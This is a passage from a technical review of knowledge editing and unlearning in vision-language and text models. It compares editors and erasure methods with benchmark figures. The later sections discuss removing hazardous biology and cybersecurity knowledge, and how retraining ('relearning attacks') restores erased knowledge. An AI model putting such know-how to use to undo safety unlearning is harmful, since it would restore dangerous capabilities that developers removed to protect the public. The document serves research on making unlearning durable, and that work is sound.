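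LDKE's classifier separates the two kinds of question much better, and LDKE has the best same-image locality in all three models. But an answer can change only if LDKE's gate opens, so a same-image locality of 23.54% in InternVL3.5 means the gate opened for at least three quarters of the questions it should have excluded. In BLIP2-OPT, it opened for at least 14%.

Gu and colleagues give the similarities only for BLIP2-OPT, so it is unclear whether InternVL3.5 entangles the questions more or the classifier worked less well there. The classifier is probably not the whole explanation, because every editor they tested had its lowest same-image locality in InternVL3.5.

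### Four units that can disable a model

Editing even a handful of neurons may be unsafe. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) searched for small sets of neurons whose removal stops a vision-language model from producing meaningful text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they ranked neurons by how strongly they activated while the model described photographs, then switched off the highest-ranked ones in order.

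Switching off four units was enough to make LLaVA's output empty or repetitive. Each unit was one entry in the output of an MLP layer, with two in layer 1 and two in layer 30, counting from zero. The same four had this effect for all ten kinds of object in the photographs. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, went from 2–3 to more than 10,000. Switching off four random units had a negligible effect.

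InstructBLIP was much more robust and needed 1,000 to 14,400 units, depending on the object. LLaVA's visual parts were robust too. Lu and colleagues had to switch off 17–30% of the image encoder's units, or 61–97% of the connector's, before the descriptions stopped matching the photographs. Even then, the model wrote fluently.

The experiment ablated the units, removing them entirely, which an edit rarely does. The four units probably keep the model's internal values in a workable range rather than hold any particular fact. The experiment also covered only two models, each with a language model of about seven billion parameters. Still, it shows that the number of units an editor changes is a poor measure of the risk, since changing these four could do more harm than altering millions of weights elsewhere.

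Partial damage could be harder to notice than a collapse. As Lu and colleagues switched off the first few units, the descriptions matched the photographs less well and some outputs contained unintelligible words, but perplexity stayed about the same. A model in this state might still answer "red" when asked the color of a shirt, so a tester should also have the edited model write longer descriptions.

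### Many edits to the same model

A user who wants a model to recognise hundreds of instruments and dishes has to edit it many times. LDKE can't handle that many edits. After ten in a row, its edit success, generality and portability all dropped to nearly zero.

Gu and colleagues blame the network that computes LDKE's weight changes. It learned to edit the original model, and each edit moves the weights further from it. MEND, which uses the same approach, failed in the same way when Li and colleagues tested it in LLaVA-1.5, where its edit success fell from 95.53% after one edit to 1.09% after 100. LDKE chooses its layers separately for every edit, but choosing better layers doesn't help if the network can no longer compute a useful change.

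Nikandrou and colleagues applied up to 250 CulturalBind edits to each model in five random orders. They left out MEND for the reason just given, and IKE because it cannot accumulate edits. For every method tested, the average over all their measures had fallen sharply after 50 edits. After 250, the average for last-layer fine-tuning was near zero in both Qwen3-VL models.

An average score near zero means that the model was answering almost nothing properly, which is worse than forgetting its edits. The average includes locality, so a model that had only lost its edits would still earn points for giving its original answers to unrelated questions.

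To find out what goes wrong as edits accumulate, Nikandrou and colleagues compared the earliest quarter of the edits with the latest quarter in Qwen3-VL 4B. If new edits overwrite old ones, the latest should succeed more often. If all the edits interfere with one another, both quarters should have low success rates. The table gives edit success in percent.

| Method | Earliest quarter | Latest quarter |
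|---|---|---|
| Connector fine-tuning | 8.8 | 53.6 |
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 19.2 | 54.4 |
| WISE, text routing | 29.6 | 24.8 |
| WISE, image routing | 29.6 | 31.2 |

Both kinds of fine-tuning clearly forget earlier edits. They also suffer some interference, since even their latest edits worked only about half the time, compared with 98–100% when each edit was made alone. WISE shows almost no difference between old and new edits, which points to interference. The distinction matters for repairing an editor because repeating old edits might reduce forgetting but would probably make interference worse.

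These figures are hard to reconcile with the collapse of last-layer fine-tuning at 250 edits. If the latest quarter of the edits worked 54.4% of the time, overall edit success must have been at least 13.6%. Nikandrou and colleagues say the comparison uses the final model, but it may come from an earlier point in the sequence.

### Locality that stays high because the edits fail

Locality can look stable, or even improve, when an editor stops working. In BLIP2-OPT, Li and colleagues found that MEND's edit success fell from 100% after one edit to 1% after 100, while its text locality rose from 60.61% to 90.42%. The first figures rest on a single edit, so the size of the increase means little, but the 90.42% is clearly not evidence of precise editing.

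Averaging the measures lets high locality hide poor edit success and generality. An editor that did nothing would score about 0% on edit success and both kinds of generality, and 100% on both kinds of locality, for an average of 40%. MEND's average after 100 edits was lower than that, at 34% in BLIP2-OPT and 28% in LLaVA-1.5. GRACE's average on CulturalBind stayed fairly flat as edits accumulated, but Nikandrou and colleagues point out that this was due to near-perfect locality. Its generality was close to zero from the first edit, and its edit success declined.

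One remedy is to give credit for an unchanged answer only when the edit itself still works:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}\{f'(v,q)=a\}\,\mathbf{1}\{f'(u,p)=f(u,p)\}$$

The first factor checks the edit, and the second checks an unrelated question about an unrelated picture. $J$ cannot exceed edit success, so MEND's score in LLaVA-1.5 after 100 edits would be at most 1.09%. Li and colleagues took a similar approach by analysing only M-ORE's successful edits. Of these, 7.2% changed the model's behaviour on unrelated inputs, and another 2.0% did so and also failed to carry over to reworded questions or new images.

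The comparison also has to use the original model as $f$. Li and colleagues' locality formula compares the model after each edit with the model just before that edit, which can hide slow drift. If each of 100 edits changed a random 1% of unrelated answers, each comparison would give 99% locality, but about 63% of the answers would have changed at least once.

### Editors designed for long sequences

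LiveEdit, ScopeEdit and ROSE are all designed to keep working after many edits. LiveEdit keeps the original weights and adds a small module for each edit, so its memory use grows with the number of edits. A router selects which modules to use for a new question. ScopeEdit, from Li and colleagues, changes the model's own weights.

This table gives Li and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5 after 100 edits, in percent. They used MMEdit's picture questions.

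| Editor | Edit success | Image generality | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 1.09 | 1.01 | 75.33 | 61.67 |
| Language-model fine-tuning | 74.55 | 66.14 | 84.15 | 65.71 |
| LiveEdit | 90.22 | 81.49 | 98.05 | 95.27 |
| ScopeEdit | 92.52 | 84.18 | 98.69 | 91.39 |

Gu and colleagues also found that LiveEdit held up over 100 edits. It seems to have solved the problem of accumulating edits, but not that of attaching them to the right pictures. In BLIP2-OPT, it gave the edited answer to every edit question shown with an unrelated picture. Its image locality of 95% is probably so high because the unrelated pictures in that test come with unrelated questions.

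ScopeEdit limits interference by shrinking updates in directions that earlier edits have used. Leaving out its division into two branches, the change to a weight matrix is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,g\,(I + C)^{-1}, \qquad C = \sum_s k_s k_s^\top$$

where $g$ is the gradient for the new edit, $\eta$ is the step size and $k_s$ is the key from earlier edit $s$. If ten earlier edits all had the same key of length 1, the update in that direction shrinks to one eleventh of its normal size. In a direction that no earlier edit used, it keeps its full size.

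This protects old edits, but it could make new ones too weak if many edits share a direction. That might happen with a hundred edits that all use the question "What is this instrument called?" ScopeEdit did well on MMEdit, where the questions vary more, so testing it on CulturalBind would be useful.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, combine a similar idea with routing. They freeze the original model and make every edit in a copy of one MLP matrix. Before each update, they remove the part of the gradient that would affect earlier edits:

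$$g \leftarrow g - g\,QQ^\top$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions that span the inputs of earlier edits. For any input $x$ that is a combination of these directions, $QQ^\top x = x$, so the new gradient gives $gx - gx = 0$ and the copy's response to $x$ stays the same.

The protection is approximate. $Q$ covers only two vectors from each edit, its last question token and the average of its visual tokens. ROSE also blocks changes to some weights after removing the unwanted part of the gradient, which can bring some of that part back. Because each edit can add two directions, 1,000 edits could use up 2,000 of the 11,008 available in a matrix the size of LLaVA-1.5-7B's.

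Song and colleagues report that ROSE's performance stays stable over 1,000 edits. A gate controls whether each new input can use the edited copy. It finds the highest similarity between the new picture and any stored picture, and separately between the new question and any stored question, so the two matches can come from different edits. For example, a photo of an oboe at a wedding could match the picture from one edit while the question about it matched the question from another, and the gate would let the input use the edited copy. Transient blindness could return in such cases, so ROSE needs to be tested with the edit question and the wrong picture.

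LiveEdit and ROSE therefore add routed modules to a model that still holds its old answers. Of the three methods, only ScopeEdit changes weights the model uses for every input.

### A checklist

A tester should run every question on both the original and the edited model, and note whether each answer stayed the same, changed to the edited answer or changed to something else.

| Test | Example after the nadaswaram edit | Failure it reveals |
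|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | "Who wrote *Don Quixote*?" | General damage to the language model |
| Unrelated picture and question | A bus: "What colour is this?" | Damage to answers about pictures, or a gate that opens for any picture |
| Edit question with the wrong picture or none | A bus: "What is this instrument called?" | An answer attached to the wording |
| Edit question with a similar object | An oboe: "What is this instrument called?" | A concept with too wide a boundary |
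| Another question about the edit picture | "What colour is the player's shirt?" | Feature entanglement |
| A long answer | "Describe this photograph in detail." | Damage to the model's writing |
| The earliest edits, after many more | The nadaswaram photograph after 250 edits | Forgetting |
| The latest edits in a long sequence | The photograph from edit 250 | Interference, or an editor that no longer works |
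| Locality for successful edits only | The bus and the nadaswaram photograph together | Locality that is high because edits fail |
| All of these with any gate forced open | The same questions | Damage that the gate hides |

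## Erasing a visual concept instead of replacing it

Sometimes the aim is to remove a concept from a model altogether, which researchers call unlearning. A person might want a company's model to stop recognising their face, or an artist might object to an image generator copying their style. Most tests of unlearning with pictures involve people, but the same problem arises with an instrument.

An edit that replaces "oboe" with "nadaswaram" has one right answer. If the edit erases the concept of a nadaswaram instead, "oboe", "a wind instrument" and "I don't know" would all be reasonable answers. The output can also be odd, as when Sato and Takagi added noise to neurons they had linked to bears and MiniGPT-4 described a photograph of a bear as "a large, dark-haired man" on a rocky outcropping. That noise was temporary, so it did not erase whatever the neurons held.

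A common standard for erasure is that the edited model should behave like one trained without the unwanted data. A model trained that way would probably call a nadaswaram an oboe, so the edited model doesn't necessarily have to leave the instrument unnamed. Failing to name it is also weak evidence of forgetting, because the model may still answer "yes" to "Is this a nadaswaram?"

### Forgetting, retention and return

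Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, measure forgetting as

$$F = 1 - A_{\text{forget}}$$

where $A_{\text{forget}}$ is the share of pictures of the erased thing that the model still names. Retention is the share of pictures of other things that it names correctly. A model that answers nothing has perfect forgetting and no retention, so neither number means much alone.

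Erased knowledge may also come back when someone trains the model further. One way to express this return is as a share of what the erasure removed:

$$B = \frac{F_{\text{erased}} - F_{\text{later}}}{F_{\text{erased}} - F_{\text{original}}}$$

If erasure raises forgetting from 20% to 100%, and further training lowers it to 60%, half of the lost recognition has returned.

### Tracing a concept in an image generator

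Some of the earliest locate-then-edit work on visual concepts used image generators. Before MultEdit, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) traced where Stable Diffusion holds concepts. Stable Diffusion has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, and a UNet, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture.

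Researchers ran causal tracing on words such as "Van Gogh", restoring one layer at a time and using CLIP to score how well the resulting picture matched the prompt. In the UNet, the layers that improved the match were spread out and depended on the type of concept. The first self-attention layer, for example, mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. In the text encoder, the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token was the only place that mattered, and it mattered for all four types of concept.

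Basu and colleagues' editor, DiffQuickFix, uses a formula to change that layer in less than a second. They report that it removes styles and objects about as well as earlier fine-tuning methods and is a thousand times faster.

The traced layer is where the encoder first combines the words of a name, so it may matter for assembling the name rather than for storing what Van Gogh's paintings look like. An edit there changes the text encoding the UNet receives but not the UNet itself. The generator can probably still paint in that style, but the usual prompt no longer produces it. The single location may also be specific to CLIP text encoders, which some other generators, such as Google's Imagen, do not use.

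### One layer and one gradient step

Cai, Tan and Asif (2024), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, choose a layer without causal tracing. Their method, SLUG, needs a forget set, such as captioned pictures of one celebrity, and a retain set of other captioned pictures. It computes the gradient of a loss on each set once, then gives every layer $l$ two scores:

$$\text{importance}(l) = \frac{\|\nabla_l L_{\text{forget}}\|}{\|\theta_l\|}, \qquad \text{alignment}(l) = \cos(\nabla_l L_{\text{forget}}, \nabla_l L_{\text{retain}})$$

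Here $\theta_l$ denotes the layer's weights. High importance means the layer strongly affects how well the celebrity's pictures match the name. Low alignment means changing the layer to erase the celebrity should disturb other pictures less. SLUG keeps the layers with the best trade-offs between importance and alignment, then changes one of them in a single step along the forget gradient, which pushes the vectors for the pictures and the name apart. A binary search sets the size of the step.

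In CLIP, SLUG reduced recognition of the target celebrities from 73.05% to zero. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of images of everyday objects, barely changed, going from 60.12% to 59.96%. Accuracy on celebrity faces fell from 61.38% to 58.32%.

In Stable Diffusion, SLUG changes the text encoder. After Cai and colleagues used it to erase Elon Musk, prompts with his name produced pictures of electronic circuits. They also erased 60 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object, one at a time. Erasure worked for 86.29% of the test pictures for styles and 75.43% for objects. Several other methods erased more, but SLUG took 39 seconds, while most of the others took several minutes or longer.

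SLUG changes one layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image encoder. Cai and colleagues erased ten celebrities separately and tested each on 100 photographs. On average, LLaVA's accuracy in naming them fell from 99.5% to 2.8%, while its score on GQA, a set of questions about pictures, fell only from 61.28% to 60.24%. But general benchmarks like GQA do not test whether the model still recognises other people, and the only evidence on this for LLaVA is a few examples.

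Like other edits to the visual side, this one does not affect answers to text questions, so a model edited this way to stop recognizing the nadaswaram in images could still describe the instrument from its name. Cai and colleagues do not claim that SLUG removes a concept completely.

### Pruning neurons by modality

An erasure that works for pictures may leave the same knowledge available in text. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, try to remove both by switching off neurons in the image encoder and the language model. Their method, MANU, records how each neuron responds to questions with pictures and to questions in text alone. It adds up four measures of the neuron's importance: differences between the two kinds of input in average activation, in how often the neuron is active and in overall strength, plus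 how much its activation varies. The score that decides which neurons to prune is

$$S_n = \frac{I(\text{forget set}, n)}{I(\text{retain set}, n) + \epsilon}$$

where $I$ is the total importance of neuron $n$ and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. MANU sets the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero.

Three of the four measures are close to zero for a neuron that responds equally to pictures and text. A neuron that responds to the nadaswaram in both pictures and text could therefore score low, even though it might be one of the most useful to remove.

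Liu and colleagues tested MANU on profiles of invented people, which they had first taught to the models. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over picture and text questions, when the models had to forget 10% of the profiles.

| Model | Neurons pruned | Profiles to forget | Profiles to keep | Real celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 49.15 | 46.68 | 51.80 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2% | 38.36 | 44.89 | 48.02 |
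| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10% | 34.81 | 34.22 | 43.10 |
| Idefics2-8B | None | 54.48 | 47.52 | 52.75 |
| Idefics2-8B | 2% | 36.49 | 43.95 | 50.81 |
| Idefics2-8B | 10% | 30.24 | 35.77 | 48.87 |

Pruning 2% of the neurons had a fairly selective effect. In LLaVA, accuracy fell by about 11 points on the profiles to forget and by two on the others. Pruning 10% lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 14 points on the profiles to forget and 12 on the others, which is closer to general damage than to erasure. Liu and colleagues call MANU a preliminary study, and they mainly compare it with other erasure methods rather than with pruning the same number of random neurons.

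### Editing along neuron paths

*Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* argues that scoring neurons one by one misses how they work together across layers. Its method, MIP-Editor, builds a path from the first layer to the last, adding at each layer the neuron that gives the path the highest score. To score a path, it raises the activations of its neurons from zero to their normal values and sums the gradients of the model's output as they rise. It finds one path in the language model, using text questions, and another in the image encoder, using pictures.

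MIP-Editor then sets the activations of these neurons to zero and retrains only them. Part of the training loss is

$$\|h'(x_f) - c\,u\|^2 + \gamma\,\|h'(x_r) - h(x_r)\|^2$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the hidden states at one chosen layer before and after the edit. The first term pushes inputs to be forgotten, $x_f$, towards a random direction $u$ with length $c$. The second keeps retained inputs, $x_r$, where they were, and $\gamma$ balances the two. The method also trains the neurons to give the right answers about retained profiles.

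The tests again used invented people. When the goal was to erase 5% of the profiles, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on questions about those people fell from 39.20% to 4.80% for picture questions and from 49.60% to 9.60% for text questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell much less, from 56.80% to 38.40% for picture questions and from 50.40% to 36.80% for text questions.

The figure of 4.80% may be too low to indicate successful erasure. The questions are probably the benchmark's multiple-choice ones, and a model with no information about a person would still get some of those right by chance. Random guessing would give 4.80% only if each question had about 21 options. The model may be avoiding the right answer, which would require it to retain some information about which answer is right.

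Qwen's accuracy on picture questions about retained profiles rose from 37.72% to 58.19%. This gain probably comes from the extra training on those profiles and could hide damage from the erasure. On a second benchmark, CLEAR, the same measure fell from 73.42% to 24.05%.

In a variant without the loss that scrambles the hidden states, Qwen correctly answered 43.60% of the picture questions about the profiles it was meant to forget, slightly more than before the edit. Locating and switching off the neurons was therefore not enough to make it forget. When a simpler activation score replaced the path search, the model forgot just as much, but its accuracy on picture questions about retained profiles fell to 2.11%, so the choice of neurons evidently helped limit the damage. Still, a comparison with random neurons would be needed to show that the paths hold the erased profiles.

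### Whether erasure depends on the right location

Cai and colleagues made a similar comparison of layers in CLIP. They erased five people, using different methods to choose which weights to change. In none of the rows below was the erased person ever the model's top answer, so the table shows the percentage of cases where the right name was still among its top five, along with percentage accuracy on other tasks.

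| Weights changed | Erased name in top five | ImageNet | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer SLUG chose | 0.0 | 59.96 | 58.32 |
| A random layer | 6.91 | 33.38 | 52.90 |
| The layer with the highest importance | 0.0 | 21.04 | 42.00 |
| All layers | 0.0 | 59.70 | 53.74 |

Editing almost any layer could make CLIP forget, but editing a random one did far more damage than editing the one SLUG chose. Editing the layer with the highest importance did even more damage, although that layer is the most sensitive to the erased person and so arguably the closest of these to "where the concept is". SLUG seems to do well because it also avoids layers that other pictures depend on, which is different from finding where a concept is stored.

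Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing in text models was nearly useless for predicting which layer to edit to erase a fact. Other researchers have gone further and decided in advance where the knowledge would be. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, using questions about invented authors.

1. They trained each model on 90% of the questions.
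2. They picked a random 10% of the output vectors of its MLP neurons and taught it the remaining questions by changing only those vectors.
3. They erased the answers to those remaining questions, changing either the same vectors or an equally large random set of others.

Using the right vectors made no significant difference. Lee and colleagues compared the two conditions across four erasure methods, two models and two measures of the trade-off between forgetting and retention, and the smallest of the 16 p-values was 0.31. They also tested three existing localization methods on ordinarily trained models, and all three did worse than random vectors.

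This is the best evidence that erasure doesn't need the right location, but it covers only the models' outputs. Editing either of two sets of weights could suppress an answer equally well, yet the answer might return more easily after one edit than after the other. The set-up is also artificial, since ordinary training does not confine new knowledge to a tenth of the vectors.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), a later study, did measure whether erased information returned. It trained OLMo models with one billion and seven billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, confining each group of people to a separate 5% of the available weights. It also measured whether erasure methods changed the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while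 a simple method that was given the right weights scored 0.915.

That method also removed the addresses well, preserved the ones meant to be kept, and had the lowest leakage after further training. For phone and driver's licence numbers, however, SimNPO, an existing method, was equally good at limiting their return without targeting the right weights.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues varied only where the erasure was applied, but did not test whether the erased knowledge returned. Boglioni and colleagues did test this, but the method given the right weights also used a different training objective from the others, which could explain some of its advantage. Applying one erasure method to the right weights and to random ones, then measuring how much knowledge returns, would separate the effect of location from that of the objective.

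Causal tracing may also miss the best place to erase a fact. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) compare the parts of a text model that look up a fact with the parts that later extract it for the answer. Tracing can point to the extraction parts, and an edit there may leave the fact in the hidden states for other parts to use. They therefore identified the lookup layers by hand, for example by training simple classifiers to find where an athlete's sport becomes readable. An earlier version of the work, *Robust Knowledge Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations*, reports that erasing facts at such parts resisted relearning better and had fewer side effects than erasure without localization.

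Erasing a visual concept in the same way would mean finding the layers that identify a nadaswaram from its visual tokens and erasing the concept there, instead of at the layers that produce the word. These studies tested only text, so they cannot show whether that would work.

### How much erased visual knowledge returns

Lin and colleagues tested how durable 13 erasure methods are in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They chose ten public figures whom the model recognised well and erased its knowledge of three. Three of the methods, SLUG, RAZOR and MMUnlearner, choose which weights to change. RAZOR selects layers or attention heads, while MMUnlearner selects individual parameters that matter more for the erased people than for retained knowledge. HFRU retrains the image encoder without searching for where the knowledge is held, and rewards the model for giving a sensible general description instead of the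 name. Gradient ascent changes all the weights to make the old answers less likely.

Results in the table are percentages. The yes/no column shows how often the model did not confirm the erased person's name when asked directly. The last column shows the return $B$ after the smallest amount of further training that Lin and colleagues tried.

| Method | Forgetting | Retention | Forgetting, yes/no | Return |
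|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 22.67 | 81.14 | 2.00 | – |
| SLUG | 95.67 | 21.29 | 11.33 | 113 |
| RAZOR | 94.00 | 40.29 | 7.00 | 101 |
| MMUnlearner | 100.00 | 86.86 | 59.00 | 0.4 |
| HFRU | 99.67 | 99.14 | 96.00 | 20 |
| Gradient ascent | 100.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0 |

SLUG looks much worse in Qwen than in LLaVA. Qwen lost most of its ability to name the seven other people, and its average on four general benchmarks fell from 59.92% to 26.28%. The two results do not contradict each other, because Lin and colleagues erased three people from a different model, but they show that a choice of layer that works well in one model may not work in another.

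After a little further training, the models edited with SLUG and RAZOR named the erased people slightly more often than the original model had. Their retention also recovered to over 80%. This suggests that the edits had mostly disrupted the models' ability to name anyone, and that the further training restored this ability, including for the erased people.

MMUnlearner also selects which weights to edit, yet hardly any of what it had erased returned at this stage. With 25 times as much training, its forgetting fell to 54.67%, although Lin and colleagues describe the sharp drop as happening later than their table shows. HFRU's forgetting fell to 3.33% at that point. Localized methods were therefore among both the least and the most durable, so it is hard to credit or blame localization itself. The table shows no return for gradient ascent only because that method left the model unable to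 name anyone.

The names' return after more training is harder to interpret, because enough training would teach them to a model that had never known them. Lin and colleagues did not include such a model for comparison. After erasure with SLUG and RAZOR, the names returned with so little training that the knowledge more likely survived than was relearned. Further training on unrelated pictures did not bring the names back, but it did reduce recognition of the other people.

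The erased names could also return without any training. Adding some general context to the question lowered SLUG's forgetting from 95.67% to 67.33% but did not affect MMUnlearner or HFRU.

The yes/no results also need some care, because the questions always used the person's true name. A model that answered "yes" to everything would score as if no one had been erased. SLUG's 11.33% could partly reflect a tendency to answer "yes". HFRU's result is more convincing, because the model rejected the names of the erased people 96% of the time and confirmed the names of the others 99% of the time.

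Lin and colleagues left out MANU and MIP-Editor, which they class as methods that intervene while a model is running. But MANU sets weights to zero and MIP-Editor retrains the neurons it selects, so the same test should be possible for both.

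## Whether editing could remove a dangerous capability

Removing a model's ability to help with dangerous laboratory work is a much larger task than erasing a person's name from it. Researchers have attempted this mainly in text-only models. Their methods can lower scores on hazardous topics to about the level of guessing, but retraining on a few hundred related questions often restores most of the answers. Controlling what a model learns during training has given more durable results, though it also has weaknesses.

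### A fact, a concept and a capability

It is a fact that people play the nadaswaram at South Indian weddings, and recognising the instrument in a photograph takes a visual concept. Working out from a player's photograph why a nadaswaram squeaks takes a capability, meaning many facts, skills and inferences used together. If the reed is split, the model has to notice the split, know how damaged reeds behave, rule out other causes and suggest something to try. Erasing the name "nadaswaram" would hardly affect this capability, because the model could still see the split and use what it knows about reeds, most of which also applies to oboes.

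The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, measures a capability of this kind. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed it to test practical help with troubleshooting laboratory experiments, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that 172 of the 279 questions require images. To answer these, a model has to interpret the image, relate it to the experiment's description and work out what probably went wrong. This takes more than any single association between a subject and an answer, and much of the knowledge involved is ordinary biology that legitimate researchers also need.

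Beam's developers used only the text questions and warn against reading their results as performance on the whole test. The same caution applies to unlearning, because checking an edited vision-language model with the text questions alone would leave out 62% of the test.

Editing could still prevent a dangerous task by removing a single piece of knowledge the task requires, as long as the user cannot supply it and the model cannot work it out from what it still knows. Removing all the required knowledge would be safer, but a real capability could involve thousands of facts, and many editors for vision-language models fail after a few hundred edits or fewer.

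### The case for localized removal

Editing a model takes seconds or minutes, whereas leaving dangerous material out of the training data means training a new model. Editing also changes only a small part of the model, so it might leave other abilities intact. A developer can edit a finished model before releasing the weights, or release an edited version later, although a later release doesn't change copies people have already downloaded.

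The remaining argument, supported mainly by Guo and colleagues, is that a well-placed edit could be harder to undo. They edited three text-only models to replace the sport associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes, fine-tuning a different set of components in each edit. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the lost knowledge when causal tracing had chosen the components, but only about 20% when the edit was in the layers that look up an athlete's sport.

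Other tests in the same study support this finding. After edits guided by causal tracing, simple classifiers could still recover the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly, but they were much less able to do so after edits to the lookup layers. The lookup-layer edits also carried over better to multiple-choice questions, where the models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than after any other kind of edit.

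There were only three sports, so a model that knew nothing about an athlete would be right about a third of the time. If the 20% figure is plain accuracy, the models did worse than guessing, probably because they were still giving the false answers from the edit. That would be evidence of a lasting replacement, not of missing knowledge.

The comparison also rests on a single task. When Guo and colleagues edited the sport of every athlete in one sport, relearning was too easy to be informative, since learning the true sport for half of them reveals it for the rest. When they edited a more varied set of facts, the model relearned almost nothing, wherever they had made the edit. They could also find the lookup layers with simple classifiers only because there were three possible answers. Troubleshooting an experiment has no such short list of answers, so it is unclear what a classifier would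 be trained to predict.

### How much survives unlearning

Much of the research on removing hazardous knowledge uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP, 2024), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that its biology section tests factual knowledge related to biological risks and does not measure dangerous capabilities directly. A model can also beat random guessing without that knowledge, since always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, compared with 25% for guessing.

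RMU is an unlearning method introduced with WMDP. Its loss scrambles the hidden states for hazardous text in much the same way as MIP-Editor's. RMU changes a few chosen layers but does not search for where each fact is held.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether RMU and two other methods remove knowledge or only hide it. They used sets of facts that cannot be guessed from one another, including a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. After unlearning all the facts in Llama 3 8B, they retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. The retraining could not teach the model these other facts, so any that came back must have survived in the weights. They measured this as

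$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned, retrained}}}{A_{\text{original, retrained}}}$$

where each $A$ is accuracy on the 157 test questions.

For facts the model had learned in its original training, recovery was at least 88% with every method. This measure slightly overstates recovery, because guessing alone earns some credit. If the original model scored 64%, for example, 88% recovery would mean a score of about 56%, which is still 80% of the distance from guessing to the original score. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on other material to 25%, retraining restored most of the target facts.

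The result was different for invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger taught to the model by fine-tuning and then tried to remove. With two of the three unlearning methods, recovery after retraining was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so those two methods may have removed nearly everything. The tests of MANU and MIP-Editor on invented people also used facts that researchers had added to a finished model, so they could make erasure look more durable than it would be for knowledge from the original training.

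In another experiment, Deeb and Roger controlled where the model stored birthdays by training only the first half of its layers on them. They then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining quickly restored it to 83%. An edit can therefore hide a fact by changing layers that come after the ones that store it. Repeating the experiment with the unlearning in the first half would show how much the location mattered.

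This kind of test doesn't work for capabilities, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. It needs facts that can't be inferred from each other, so they removed WMDP's skill-based questions. A model retrained on half of the exercises in a programming course will get better at the other half whether or not it could program before.

### Unlearning that resists retraining

Some newer methods hold up much better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, start from the observation that hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, which many inputs share. Ordinary unlearning changes the model mainly along these directions, and retraining on related facts quickly reverses the change. They estimate the share of the change along direction $k$ that retraining undoes as

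$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the hidden states along that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ is 3 for a shared direction, so retraining undoes 95% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it undoes only 3%. The formula comes from a linear approximation, but the measured changes followed the same pattern.

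Their method, MCU, removes the shared directions from the hidden states before computing the unlearning loss, so that unlearning changes the other directions instead. They combined it with two existing techniques. MLP Breaking pushes each MLP layer's output away from its original direction, and CIR removes the shared directions from the weight updates. None of the three involves locating individual facts.

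The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B in percent. The retraining test comes from Deeb and Roger. MMLU is a general knowledge test, and the original model scored 65.1% on it.

| Topic and method | Before | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, RMU | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| Biology, MLP Breaking | 64.0 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| Biology, MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.0 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
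| Biology, MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| Cybersecurity, MLP Breaking | 57.6 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| Cybersecurity, MLP Breaking + CIR | 57.6 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| Cybersecurity, MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

Right after unlearning, every method scores close to guessing, so those scores are almost no help in telling which methods last. RMU badly damaged general knowledge, and retraining restored most of the accuracy it had removed. With all three newer techniques together, biology accuracy stayed near 25% after retraining, and MMLU fell by less than a point.

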